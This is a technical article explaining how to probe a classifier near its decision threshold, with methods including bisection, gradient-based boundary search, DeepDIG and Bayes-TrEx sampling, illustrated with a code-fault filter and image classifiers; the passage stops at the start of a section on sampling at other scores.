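# Probing a classifier near its decision threshold: sampling boundary inputs, finding blind spots and reading sensitive features

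## Scores, thresholds and what counts as near

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Testers probe a classifier near its threshold by collecting inputs whose scores are close to it, changing them slightly, and recording which changes alter the decision. They do this to find errors that an ordinary test misses and to learn which properties of an input the decision depends on.

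Classifiers of program code have existed for years. *Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code* (2020) reports test accuracies between 77.97% and 98.08% for CuBERT, a language model of code fine-tuned on several classification tasks. Suppose a filter marks Python functions, one at a time, as faulty or sound. It gives each function a *score*, a number between 0 and 1 for the class "faulty". The *threshold*, the score at which the decision changes, is 0.5. A function that averages a list of prices scores 0.38, so the filter passes it. If a programmer then introduces a bug by starting the loop at the second price instead of the first, the score rises to 0.62 and the filter marks the function as faulty.

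A neural network usually computes a *logit* first and then converts it to the score p. The logit is ln(p/(1−p)), which puts the score on an unbounded scale. It is 0 when the score is 0.5, about 4.6 when the score is 0.99, and negative when the score is below 0.5. In the example, the bug moved the logit from −0.49 to 0.49.

The *decision boundary* is the set of all inputs whose score equals the threshold. With more than two classes, it is where the top two tie, which can happen when both scores are well below 0.5. The logit gap, the top class's logit minus the runner-up's, then measures how close the two classes are to a tie. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, define the boundary without using scores, as the set of points for which every surrounding region, however small, contains inputs with different decisions.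 Few real inputs lie exactly on the boundary, so testers allow a tolerance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) accepts a point as on the boundary if the two competing logits differ by no more than a small fixed amount. A *boundary input* is an input whose score lies within a stated tolerance of the threshold.

To be useful, a boundary input must also be a *valid input*, meaning that it belongs to the task and a competent person could label it correctly. A random string of brackets and letters can score 0.5, but it isn't a program, and no programmer could say whether it is faulty. A tester learns little from such inputs about how the filter will do its job.

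Accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't show how narrowly the classifier made each decision, and the set may contain few close calls. In the image classifier of *ShiftGuard* (2026), for example, the top score averaged 0.981, with a standard deviation of 0.074. Accuracy can therefore miss changes among the close calls. Kiseleva (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, compressed the weights of an image classifier to 6 bits each. Accuracy fell by only 0.0029 even though 5.3% of the decisions on held-out images changed, because most of the changes cancelled out or swapped one wrong answer for another. In the band of images with the smallest logit gaps, 24.5% of the decisions changed. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, found two models whose accuracies on handwritten digits differed by 0.01. A local search with a fixed reach and budget flipped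 their decisions at rates 65 percentage points apart. A tester working near the threshold hopes to find such differences, learn which edits flip decisions and judge whether those edits should matter.

### Near in score, near in distance

"Near the threshold" can mean either that an input's score is close to the threshold or that its *boundary distance* is small. Boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the decision, under a stated measure of size. For images, that measure is often the Euclidean length of the change in pixel values; for code, it might be the number of edited tokens. The research literature tends to call the gap between score and threshold the logit margin, and the boundary distance simply the margin. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the logit margin as a gap between outputs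 and the margin as a distance in input space.

A score can be a poor guide to how far an input is from the decision boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, show a handwritten 8 that their network classified as a 3 with a score of 98%. Yet a change of length 0.16 was enough to reach the boundary between 3 and 8, while the boundary with class 4 was 2.16 away. More than 73% of the mistakes on that dataset had scores of 80% or higher, and almost all of them lay close to a boundary.

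Conversely, an input can have a score near the threshold and still be far from it in distance. Suppose the code filter gives a function a score of 0.52. A tester renames its variables, reorders its statements and deletes a check, but the score stays between 0.51 and 0.53 because the filter's output is nearly flat around that function.

In some special cases the two senses of "near" coincide. For a linear classifier, the logit changes at the same rate everywhere, so it is proportional to distance from the boundary. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) derives the same relation for an ideal classifier of two classes with Gaussian noise, in which the score depends only on the signed distance from the boundary. The relation may not hold for real networks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) ranked test images by logit gap and again by estimated boundary distance,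 for 32 image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors). The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put between 64% and about 92% of pairs in the same order. A tester who used the logit gap to catch 95% of the fragile images would also have flagged 83% of the robust ones with the worst model and 12% with the best.

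Researchers often use a classifier's score to judge how far an input is from the decision boundary. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) does this when it sorts census records into five bands of confidence. This approach needs a check that the score tracks distance on the model at hand.

Distance also has a weakness as a measure, because in ordinary image networks nearly every image is close to the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, started from 100 correctly classified photographs and looked for the nearest boundary point, then the nearest at right angles to the first direction, and so on. The distance grew slowly, and for the ordinarily trained network the changes became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther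 out and made it flatter. A small boundary distance in pixels is therefore weak evidence that an image is unusual, unless the model's distances vary enough to tell images apart.

### The linear estimate of boundary distance

Finding the exact boundary distance of a deep network is intractable in general, and most work begins with an estimate. Let g(x) be the logit gap at input x; for two classes and a threshold of 0.5 it is just the logit. Let ∇g(x) be its gradient, the list of rates at which g changes with each number in the input. Then

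boundary distance ≈ |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖,

where ‖∇g(x)‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. The reasoning is that of a walker going downhill. If g shrinks at a steady rate of ‖∇g‖ per unit of distance in the steepest direction, a gap of |g| takes |g|/‖∇g‖ units to close. An input with a logit of 4.6 and a gradient of length 46 is an estimated 0.1 from the boundary. One with a logit of 0.2 and a gradient of length 0.01 is an estimated 20 away. Closeness in score concerns the numerator alone, which is why the two senses of "near" come apart.

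The logit rarely changes at a steady rate as an input moves toward the boundary. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) works out how this affects an estimate of how far a rejected person must move to be accepted. If d is the estimated distance and κ is the curvature of the logit g along its gradient, then after a step of length d the linear term exactly cancels the initial gap to the threshold, leaving about κd²/2. The step therefore overshoots the boundary if κ is positive and falls short if κ is negative. The error in the distance is roughly |κ|d²/(2‖∇g‖), so doubling the estimated distance tends to quadruple the error.

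The value and gradient at a single point don't reveal the sign of κ, which varies a great deal in practice. With the same kind of small network and no special training, Yueksel's step moved every rejected applicant across the threshold on a German credit dataset, 74% on the COMPAS criminal-justice data, and 0.26% on the Adult census data.

The size of the error can be just as bad. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared the estimate with boundary points they had computed for a 12-layer network that separated ships from planes. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 very close to the boundary, and by a factor of sometimes 20 or more farther out. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019), by contrast, the estimate was typically accurate even for small networks and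 improved as they grew from 938 parameters to 6.4 million. But those test points lay between two boundaries under comparison, so the distances were probably short, and the estimate should be most accurate at short distances.

The gradient's direction is more reliable than the distance estimated from it. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along the gradient for the actual crossing, the distance to it averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point they could find. For 7% of the images, the path left the range of possible images before it crossed a boundary. Yueksel also recommends searching along the gradient wherever the tester has enough compute, which in that implementation means 189 evaluations per input. This approach doesn't work for some classifiers. A tree ensemble's score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, and a classifier of programs takes discrete tokens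 as input, with no token halfway between "<" and "<=".

### Why the score scale misleads

The score compresses the logit unevenly. If z is the logit, the score is p = 1/(1+e^(−z)), and its slope with respect to z is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, uses the same factor to explain why training points near the boundary have the most influence on its position.

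Suppose an edit adds 1 to the logit of any function a tester applies it to. A function that scored 0.5 now scores 0.731, and one that scored 0.99 now scores 0.9963. Measured by score, the filter appears 37 times as sensitive to the edit in the first function as in the second, although the logit changed by the same amount in both. Large score changes reported for boundary inputs therefore partly reflect where the tester chose to sample. Logits are not a natural unit either, but a network's last layer adds up its contributions on that scale, so equal contributions produce equal changes.

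The linear estimate of distance to the boundary is also less accurate when computed from scores instead of logits. If a classifier's logit z is linear in the input, the logit version of the estimate is exact. At a score of 0.99, it gives 4.6/‖∇z‖, while the same formula applied to scores gives 0.49 divided by 0.0099‖∇z‖, or 49.5/‖∇z‖, which is nearly eleven times too far. At a score of 0.6, the two versions differ by only 3%. Yueksel proves more generally that stretching the scale without moving its zero preserves every decision but changes the estimate, unless the stretch is multiplication by a constant. On three datasets, the success rate of the estimated step ranged from 0 to 1 across a set of such stretches. The arithmetic can also fail far from the boundary, where the gradient of the training loss shrinks as the score saturates. Burfitt and colleagues trained networks well past their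 best test performance and found that this gradient often came out as exactly zero there.

Thresholds other than 0.5 are common. A team that sends flagged functions to a human reviewer might set 0.2, and a team that blocks them automatically might set 0.9. For a threshold t, the numerator of the linear estimate becomes |z − ln(t/(1−t))|. If the tolerance is stated as a probability, its width in logits depends on the threshold. A band of 0.05 on either side of 0.5 is 0.40 wide in logits, while the same band around 0.9 is 1.21 wide and reaches farther above the threshold than below. Stating the tolerance in logits keeps the band symmetric and equally wide at every threshold.

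Scores may also be uncalibrated. A score is calibrated if, among inputs that score 0.7, about 70% belong to the class. In another experiment by Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, on breast-cancer data, every mistake had a score of at least 0.974. A threshold of 0.5 on such a model still marks where the decision changes, which is all a probe needs, but inputs at that threshold don't have even odds of belonging to the class. A common way to calibrate scores is to divide every logit by a constant. This doesn't change the linear estimate or the boundary for a threshold of 0.5, but it moves the boundary for a threshold of 0.9 unless someone converts the threshold too. With a divisor of 2, for example, a score of 0.95 drops to about 0.81, which is below 0.9.

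### What each level of access allows

With full access to the model, a tester can compute logits, gradients and curvature, and everything above is available.

A tester who sees only scores can convert them back to logits, provided the service doesn't round them much. A printed 0.99 can stand for any logit from 4.18 to 5.29. For numeric inputs, the tester can approximate the gradient by nudging one number at a time, which takes 3,072 extra queries for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. Another option is to sample at random. In *zoNNscan*, Jaouen and Le Merrer (2018) drew points from a small box around an image, 10,000 by default, and averaged the entropy of their scores, which is 0 when one class has the entire score and 1 when all classes score equally. For one network, the average was 0.35 around ordinary digits and 0.69 around digits on which different models disagreed. This index measures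 closeness in score, so it would stay low if the box contained a sharp boundary with confident scores on both sides.

A tester who sees only decisions can't compute either half of the linear estimate, but can still take two numeric inputs with opposite decisions and repeatedly halve the interval between them that contains the crossing. Twenty queries narrow that interval to about a millionth of its original length. At the crossing, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) estimates the direction of the gradient, though not its length, from the yes-or-no answers to many small random changes. For text and code, closeness can be judged from an input's neighbours. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) counts how many other decisions occur among the neighbours, and treats the input as off the boundary if there are none. For the code filter, the neighbours might be all programs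 one token away. According to the paper, the neighbours in some regions agree because the classifier gives them all the same wrong answer.

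## Finding boundary points in numeric inputs

A classifier receives images, tables and embeddings as lists of numbers. (An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input, such as a sentence or a program, before it computes a score.) A tester can therefore draw a straight line from one input to another and query the classifier at any point along it. The choice of line affects which boundary point the tester finds and which features seem to matter.

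### Bisection between two inputs

The simplest method is the halving search mentioned earlier for testers who see only decisions:

1. Take two inputs that get different decisions.
2. Query the point halfway between them.
3. Replace the endpoint that has the same decision as the halfway point.
4. Repeat until the two endpoints are close enough.

The endpoints always have different decisions, so there is always a crossing between them.

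Suppose a classifier with features a and b has a logit of 2a + b − 3 and a score threshold of 0.5. Its boundary is the line 2a + b = 3. A tester searches from (0, 0), where the logit is −3, to (0, 5), where it is 2.

| Fraction of the way | Point | Logit | Interval that contains the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 2.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | (0, 3.75) | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | (0, 3.125) | 0.125 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
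| 0.5625 | (0, 2.8125) | −0.1875 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 0.59375 | (0, 2.96875) | −0.03125 | 0.59375 to 0.625 |

Bisection converges on (0, 3), at distance 3 from the start, but the nearest boundary point is (1.2, 0.6), at distance 1.34. The search changed only b because the tester chose a second input that differed from the start only in b. A tester who compared the start with the end might therefore conclude that the decision depends on b alone, but the shortest path to the boundary changes a twice as much as b.

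A tester also has to choose when to stop the search. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) stops when the scores of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. This rule can fail on a tree ensemble, whose score may jump from 0.4 to 0.6 without taking any value in between. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) stops when the interval is shorter than a set fraction of the line, usually 0.001. This rule works for any classifier, but its precision depends on how far apart the two starting inputs were. With either rule, if the line crosses the boundary three times, the search finds only one crossing and gives no sign of the others.

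Sin and Toutounchian apply bisection to tabular data to find the smallest change to a person's record that would alter the decision. They sample pairs of correctly classified records from two classes, bisect each pair, and discard any boundary point that breaks a constraint, for example by lowering the person's age. They then return the remaining point nearest to the person's record. On four datasets, the changes were 5% to 50% smaller than those from two existing software packages.

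Bisection can produce invalid values for categories. If a table codes "employed" as 1 and "unemployed" as 0, it can return 0.6, which is neither. Sin and Toutounchian leave such fractions unrounded, and they usually discard boundary points whose categories differ from those of the person being classified. A mixture of two records keeps a category intact only if both records share it or nearly share it, so a table with many categories may leave few usable points. If none is left, they hold the categories fixed and search within 20% of each remaining value for the point closest to the boundary. That point may not change the decision. Pairing records that already have the same categories is simpler.

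With images, the main difficulty is that a third class can lie between the two endpoints. Halfway between a car and a bird, the classifier may output "frog", and the algorithm of Karimi and colleagues then returns a failure. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Random pairs of cars and birds gave a boundary point between those two classes 12% of the time with one network and 14% with another. When they paired each image with its nearest counterpart in the embedding, the rates rose to 14% and 38%. A tester who doesn't need a particular class on the far side can avoid these failures by treating every output other than "car" as one class.

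Even when bisection succeeds, the image it produces tends to be odd. A point between two photographs is a weighted average of their pixels, and in a dataset of clothing the boundary points showed trousers and a pullover laid over each other. Few people would submit such an image, and it may have no correct label.

### Crossing with a small change, then bisecting

Overlays appear because the two endpoints are different pictures. A tester can avoid them by using a slightly altered copy of the first input as the second endpoint. The tester first looks for a small change that alters the decision, usually with the help of the gradient, and then bisects between the original and the altered copy.

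Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, use this method to split a trained classifier into one smaller network per class. They want the recombined parts to decide as the original did, especially near the boundary. They look for inputs there with projected gradient descent, which raises the classifier's loss in small steps while limiting the total change to the input. This crosses the boundary but may land well past it, so they bisect back to it. They use the boundary points, along with ordinary inputs, to choose which units each part should keep. They tested the reassembled model on the fifth of inputs with the smallest logit gaps. It disagreed with the original on 5% of them for a text dataset with 14 topics, and on 21% for a news dataset with four.

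An early form of the method is DeepDIG, which Karimi and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper. It crosses the boundary twice before bisecting:

1. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, learns to redraw images of one class so that the classifier assigns them to a second class. Its training loss is the squared difference from the original image plus 0.8 times the classifier's loss for the second class.
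2. Another autoencoder learns to redraw those images so that the classifier assigns them to the first class again.
3. Bisection between the two redrawn images finds the crossing.

Both endpoints now lie close to the boundary, so the line between them is short and less likely to pass through a third class. On CIFAR-10 the success rate rose to 71% and 74% for the two networks. DeepDIG's points were no closer to the boundary in score than those from plain bisection, since both methods reached very small score differences, but DeepDIG improved the success rate and the look of the images. Karimi and colleagues judged by eye that the redrawn digits and clothes resembled real ones, while the cars and birds were recognisable but had lost their colours.

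DeepDIG takes a lot of training to set up. It needs two autoencoders for every ordered pair of classes, each trained for 5,000 steps in the paper. A classifier with ten classes has 90 ordered pairs, so covering its whole boundary takes 180 autoencoders. *ABLE* (2025), a method for explaining single decisions, also crosses the boundary twice, but it runs an ordinary adversarial attack on each input in both directions and keeps the resulting pair.

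*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for tabular data that uses only the classifier's decisions during its search. It makes random valid changes of growing size until the decision flips, then bisects between the last unflipped record and the first flipped one. It then moves features back toward their original values one at a time, keeping each move only if the decision stays flipped. Categorical features switch between permitted values, and numeric features stay within their permitted ranges. The number of bisection queries grows with the logarithm of the precision, and the last stage needs at most a fixed number of queries per feature.

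Moving features back toward their original values shortens the change but doesn't guarantee the shortest one. In the worked example, suppose the search reaches (0, 3). Feature a is already at its original value, and any reduction in b flips the decision back, so the procedure stops. This point is still 2.24 times as far from the start as the nearest boundary point.

Kazoom and colleagues choose and measure changes with SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. The boundary point they find therefore depends partly on an earlier estimate of which features matter, so a tester can't treat it as independent evidence for that estimate. Their query count also leaves out the queries needed to compute the SHAP values.

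### Searching for the nearest boundary point

A tester with access to gradients can search for the smallest change that alters the decision and keeps the input within its permitted range. In the worked example, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so a single step along it reaches (1.2, 0.6). On a curved boundary, the search has to adjust its direction and may miss a closer point, so the distance it finds is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary find their flip points with this kind of search.

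A tester without access to gradients can still find the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a study of how to reconstruct a network from its decisions, describes how. The tester starts at a boundary point, steps slightly off it, and measures how far each feature alone must move to reach the boundary again. The reciprocals of those distances are the components of the perpendicular direction.

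In the example, a tester who has bisected to (0, 3) might step back to (0, 2.9), where the logit is −0.1. Raising either a by 0.05 or b by 0.1 reaches the boundary. The reciprocals of these changes are 20 and 10, so a has twice the effect of b. This corrects the impression that only b matters, without requiring the tester to find the nearest boundary point. After bisection, the direction of the boundary at the crossing is a better guide to sensitivity than the difference between the start and the end. On a curved boundary, this direction applies only near that crossing.

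This procedure takes one bisection per feature. At 20 queries per bisection, a 32 by 32 pixel colour image needs about 61,000 queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* uses random changes instead, which give a rougher estimate of the direction but let the tester choose how many queries to use.

Which boundary point is nearest also depends on the features' units, which matters most for tables. Suppose the tester records b in units a tenth as large, so that the logit becomes 2a + 0.1b − 3. The nearest boundary point is now (1.496, 0.075). Before the rescaling, b changed half as much as a, but now it changes by only 0.0075 in its old units. A tester should therefore state how the features are scaled (for instance, each divided by its standard deviation) before drawing conclusions from the nearest point.

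The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so the linear estimate of boundary distance is exact for the embeddings that layer takes as input. The gradient is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. However, it can be hard to turn a boundary embedding back into an input. Karimi and colleagues had no way to turn an arbitrary embedding into an image, and a point between the embeddings of two programs may not correspond to any program.

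A linear separator fitted to the embeddings of training images classified more than 99% of test images correctly. On DeepDIG's boundary images, it agreed with DeepDIG's starting class between 37% and 83% of the time, depending on the network. The embeddings of the boundary images also occupied a different region from those of real images. An image can therefore look ordinary to a person and still have an embedding unlike that of any real example.

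### One image has many nearby boundary points

The worked example has a single nearest point and a flat boundary. The perpendicular searches by Paiton and colleagues show how closely a real network resembles this. They tested two kinds of network, each with and without adversarial training, on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten from each class.

They found 50 directions for each image. The search minimised a combination of the length of the change and a term that rewarded misclassification, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. To explore the space between these directions, they took the first two, the first three and so on, drew 100 random mixtures from each set, and bisected along each mixture to find the boundary.

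The boundary was close in nearly all of the 50 directions. Moving each image a distance of 0.25 along its first direction reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%. Moving it the same distance along the tenth direction reduced accuracy to 10.48%, so the decision changed for roughly nine images in ten. The boundary was usually close between the directions too, with occasional gaps where it was much farther away.

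Paiton and colleagues did not count mixtures that reached the boundary only after a pixel had left its permitted range. This excluded up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinarily trained network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded crossings were probably the more distant ones, so the average distances may make the boundary seem closer than it is.

A single flat boundary could not produce this pattern. In the worked example, the direction perpendicular to the shortest path is (1, −2), and moving any distance along it leaves the logit at −3. If dozens of perpendicular directions all reach a boundary at similar distances, either the boundary bends around the image or the boundaries of several classes meet nearby.

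Paiton and colleagues directly measured how the boundary bends, for 50 images and ten directions each. Their measure, principal curvature, is 0 for a flat surface and 1/r in every direction for a sphere of radius r. At every point they examined, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved in the directions their search had found than in random ones, and more curved between an image and its altered copy than between two test images. Bisection between real images therefore samples a flatter part of the boundary than an attack does, and what a tester learns from one may not hold for the other.

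Adversarial training affected the results more than the choice of network did. At a distance of 0.25 along the first direction, the adversarially trained network was still 79.93% accurate. At a distance of 1, its accuracy was 36.33% along the first direction and 73.57% along the tenth, so moving along the first direction reduced accuracy much more than moving along the later ones. In one of the two kinds of network, adversarial training increased the variety of classes just across the boundary for eight of the ten original classes.

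On an ordinarily trained network, a tester who keeps one boundary point per input is keeping one of at least 50 that are almost equally close. A slightly different search might have returned another, so the pixels that changed, and even the class on the far side of the boundary, may reflect the search as much as the classifier. Keeping about ten points in perpendicular directions is safer, and a feature that changes in most of them is stronger evidence than one that changes only in the nearest. A single point is more informative on an adversarially trained network, where the distance to the boundary varies more with direction.

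The directions must also stay perpendicular. A common shortcut adds a change to an image and then clips any pixel that falls outside the allowed range. When Paiton and colleagues applied this shortcut to 100 images of digits, no pair of directions remained perpendicular. The search itself should keep pixels within range, as theirs did.

### Measuring how much boundary lies in a region

A tester can also estimate how much boundary lies around an input or a set of inputs. Burfitt and colleagues measure the volume of a thin layer that extends a small distance ε on both sides of the boundary. This volume is about 2ε times the boundary's area. They draw random points in a chosen region, take one gradient step of size ε from each, and calculate the share whose decision changes. A single step can miss a crossing, so the result is in principle a lower limit.

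They measured this around the training images and around boundary points found by bisection. To find the boundary points, they took 10,000 pairs of training images and halved the segment between each pair ten times. They then drew 100,000 random points from small boxes around the boundary points. The sampling error doesn't grow with the number of pixels, and in one test the estimates settled after about 6,000 points.

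Burfitt and colleagues then varied dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. In convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the boundary volume around the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Around the bisected points, it mostly rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no such stable pattern. Boundary volume can help a tester compare versions of a suitable model, but it doesn't show which edits flip a decision.

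A tester who can see a classifier's scores but not its gradients can use Jaouen and Le Merrer's local boundary entropy, which averages the uncertainty of the scores in a box around an input. They tested it on digit images altered to cause errors, with boxes that extended 0.025 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.90 around altered digits and 0.35 around ordinary ones for one network, but 0.53 and 0.24 for another, so a cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another.

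The size of the box also matters. When Jaouen and Le Merrer widened it to cover every possible image, the class "8" took up the most space in a digit classifier and "truck" took up the most in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost every point in a box that large is random noise, so these results are weak evidence of how either classifier handles real images.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Work per boundary point | Typical result |
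|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection between two real inputs | Decisions | 10 to 20 queries | A blend of two images, or a record with fractional categories |
| Gradient attack, then bisection | Gradients | One attack, then 10 to 20 queries | The original image with a small, often invisible change |
| DeepDIG | Gradients | A short bisection, after training two autoencoders per ordered pair of classes | A redrawn image that usually resembles one class |
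| Table search of Kazoom and colleagues | Decisions, plus SHAP values | Bisection, then a limited number of queries per feature | A record with permitted values |
| Nearest-point search of Paiton and colleagues | Gradients | One full optimisation per direction | The original image with a change close to the smallest possible |

Bisection takes the least computation to show that a boundary exists between two inputs, and it is a good first step when the tester sees only the classifier's decisions. To learn what the classifier is sensitive to, the tester should also measure the boundary's direction at the crossing. When gradients are available, an attack followed by bisection finds boundary points close to real images with a moderate amount of computation. Searching for the nearest boundary point takes more computation, but is worthwhile when the distance itself matters, for example when comparing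 two models.

None of these methods guarantees a valid input. A record can have a permitted value in every column and still describe an impossible person, such as a retired ten-year-old. For images, the length of the change doesn't reliably predict whether the picture will still look like its original class. Paiton and colleagues show a ship that could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, and a horse that is still clearly a horse after a longer change of 1.2.

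## Sampling boundary inputs that resemble real data

The searches described so far can keep every pixel within its permitted range, but the resulting image may still show nothing recognisable. About 10^1888 different grey images fit in a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and hardly any of them look like a digit. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled from this whole space for a network that separates handwritten zeros from ones with 97.8% accuracy. Their sampler moves toward logits it has rarely visited, so its samples have logits spread from −55 to 18. Real test digits have logits between −20 and 12, and the decision boundary is at 0. The researchers saw no recognisable digit among hundreds of samples, including many with logits typical of real digits.

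Samples like these can also draw attention to the wrong feature. As the logit rose, more of the samples had a black background, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the network relies heavily on the background. But nearly all the real digits in this dataset have a black background, so this sensitivity may never affect a decision that matters.

A tester can avoid such noise by searching only among inputs that a model of the data can produce. For images, this model is usually a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into an image. The tester changes the latent vector instead of the pixels. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into latent vectors and rebuild them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. GAN images are usually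 sharper than VAE images, which tend to be blurry.

### Drawing inputs at a chosen score

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, turned this idea into a sampling method. The tester picks a target score s, and the method draws inputs x from the distribution

p(x | f(x) = s) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = s | x),

where f(x) is the classifier's score and p(x) describes how common x is in the data. Among all inputs with exactly the target score, common ones turn up more often than strange ones. The set of inputs with a given score is a level set, and for two classes the decision boundary is the level set at the threshold.

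This distribution is zero everywhere off the level set, so a search that starts elsewhere has no way to tell whether it is getting closer. Bayes-TrEx therefore widens the level set. It replaces the second factor with a Gaussian weight,

exp(−(f(x) − s)² / (2σ²)),

and sets σ to 0.05. With a target of 0.5, a score of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.135 relative to a score of 0.5, and a score of 0.7 gets 0.0003. A smaller σ would keep the samples closer to the target but make them harder to find.

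Because the weight multiplies p(x), it acts as a soft tolerance. An image scoring 0.7 is as likely to be sampled as one scoring 0.5 if images like it are about 3,000 times as common. A tester should therefore check the scores of the returned samples. When Booth and colleagues sampled digits halfway between 1 and 7, the scores for 1 and 7 both averaged 0.49, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03.

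A classifier with ten classes needs a stricter rule, since a score of 0.5 for one class doesn't mean that a second class ties with it. Bayes-TrEx uses two Gaussians in this case. One is centered on a gap of 0 between the scores of the two chosen classes, and the other on a gap of 0.5 between the smaller of those scores and the highest score among the other classes. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 miss the first target by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. If both Gaussians have a width of 0.05, the combined weight is 0.000045, compared with 0.135 for a score of 0.6 under the simpler rule.

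With a generator g, the method samples latent vectors z in proportion to p(z) times the weight of the score f(g(z)), and then draws the corresponding images. It does this with a Markov chain, a sequence of samples in which each one is a modified version of the last. Booth and colleagues used two kinds:

- Random-walk Metropolis proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that raises the target density, and otherwise accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. Between two equally common images, it always accepts a move from a score of 0.7 to 0.6, but accepts the reverse move only about once in 400 tries.
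- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient. It gives the latent vector a random push and follows the path of a ball rolling over a surface that is lowest where the target density is highest. This allows long moves that still end at likely points.

They used the first for CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The renderer has no usable gradient, but a tester can propose a new position or colour for an object. They used the second for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with a VAE or a GAN as the generator.

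There is no reliable way to tell whether a chain has run long enough. Booth and colleagues stopped after 500 samples for scenes and 2,000 for digits and clothing, partly because of the computing time. At the speeds they report, each chain takes about half an hour for scenes, 40 minutes for digits and an hour for clothing on one graphics card. An empty result could mean that the chain was too short.

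### Why realistic boundary inputs are scarce

With the VAE, Bayes-TrEx found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothing classes. It found none between 0 and 7, which look quite different. The ordinary test sets covered far fewer pairs. Only 12 of the 10,000 test digits had two scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and they covered 10 pairs. The clothing test set had 162 such images, covering 12 pairs.

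Bayes-TrEx rarely found ambiguous images with the GAN. The GAN models the data better than the VAE by a common measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. For digits, the FID was 11.83 with the GAN and 72.33 with the VAE. Either the Markov chain couldn't move efficiently through the GAN's latent space, or the classifier rarely gives close scores to sharp, realistic images.

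To find out whether the classifier or the sampler caused the scarcity of ambiguous images, Booth and colleagues trained a deliberately ambiguous control classifier. For every image of a digit, it learned to give a score of 0.5 to that digit and 0.5 to the next one, with 0 following 9. They ran the sampler again with the same GAN, and it succeeded for all ten neighbouring pairs. They concluded that the scarcity came from the ordinary classifier.

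The control shows that the chain can work in the GAN's latent space, but it is an easier test than the original. Every realistic zero is a boundary input between 0 and 1 for the control classifier, so the target covers about a tenth of all images. An ordinary classifier's boundary may be a thin strip between regions where the scores are nearly flat, and a chain could fail to find it. The 12 ambiguous digits among 10,000 real ones are better evidence that the classifier is responsible, because no generator or sampler was involved.

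Bayes-TrEx found no ambiguous CLEVR scenes either. The classifier was right only about 60% of the time, so it should have been unsure about many scenes, and Booth and colleagues suspect that it is overconfident. They didn't run a control classifier on scenes, so they can't rule out that the sampler failed.

Larger networks can also give few scores near the threshold. In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues trained a GAN to produce images that 50 small classifiers scored close to 0.5 on average. They then gave these images to two pretrained networks, ConvNext and a vision transformer (ViT), adapted to the same tasks. On images between an 8 and a 9, ConvNext's scores were on average 0.48 away from 0.5, and ViT's were 0.39 away.

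The 50 classifiers can average 0.5 on an image even if half of them score it near 0 and the other half near 1. Some of the images may therefore be clear eights or nines, and no human labelled them to check. But the two networks gave similar results, 0.49 and 0.41, on a separately made set of ambiguous digits. An image that looks ambiguous to a person, or scores near 0.5 on another model, may be far from the threshold of the classifier under test, so the tester has to score it on that classifier before calling it a boundary input.

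### Sampling at other scores

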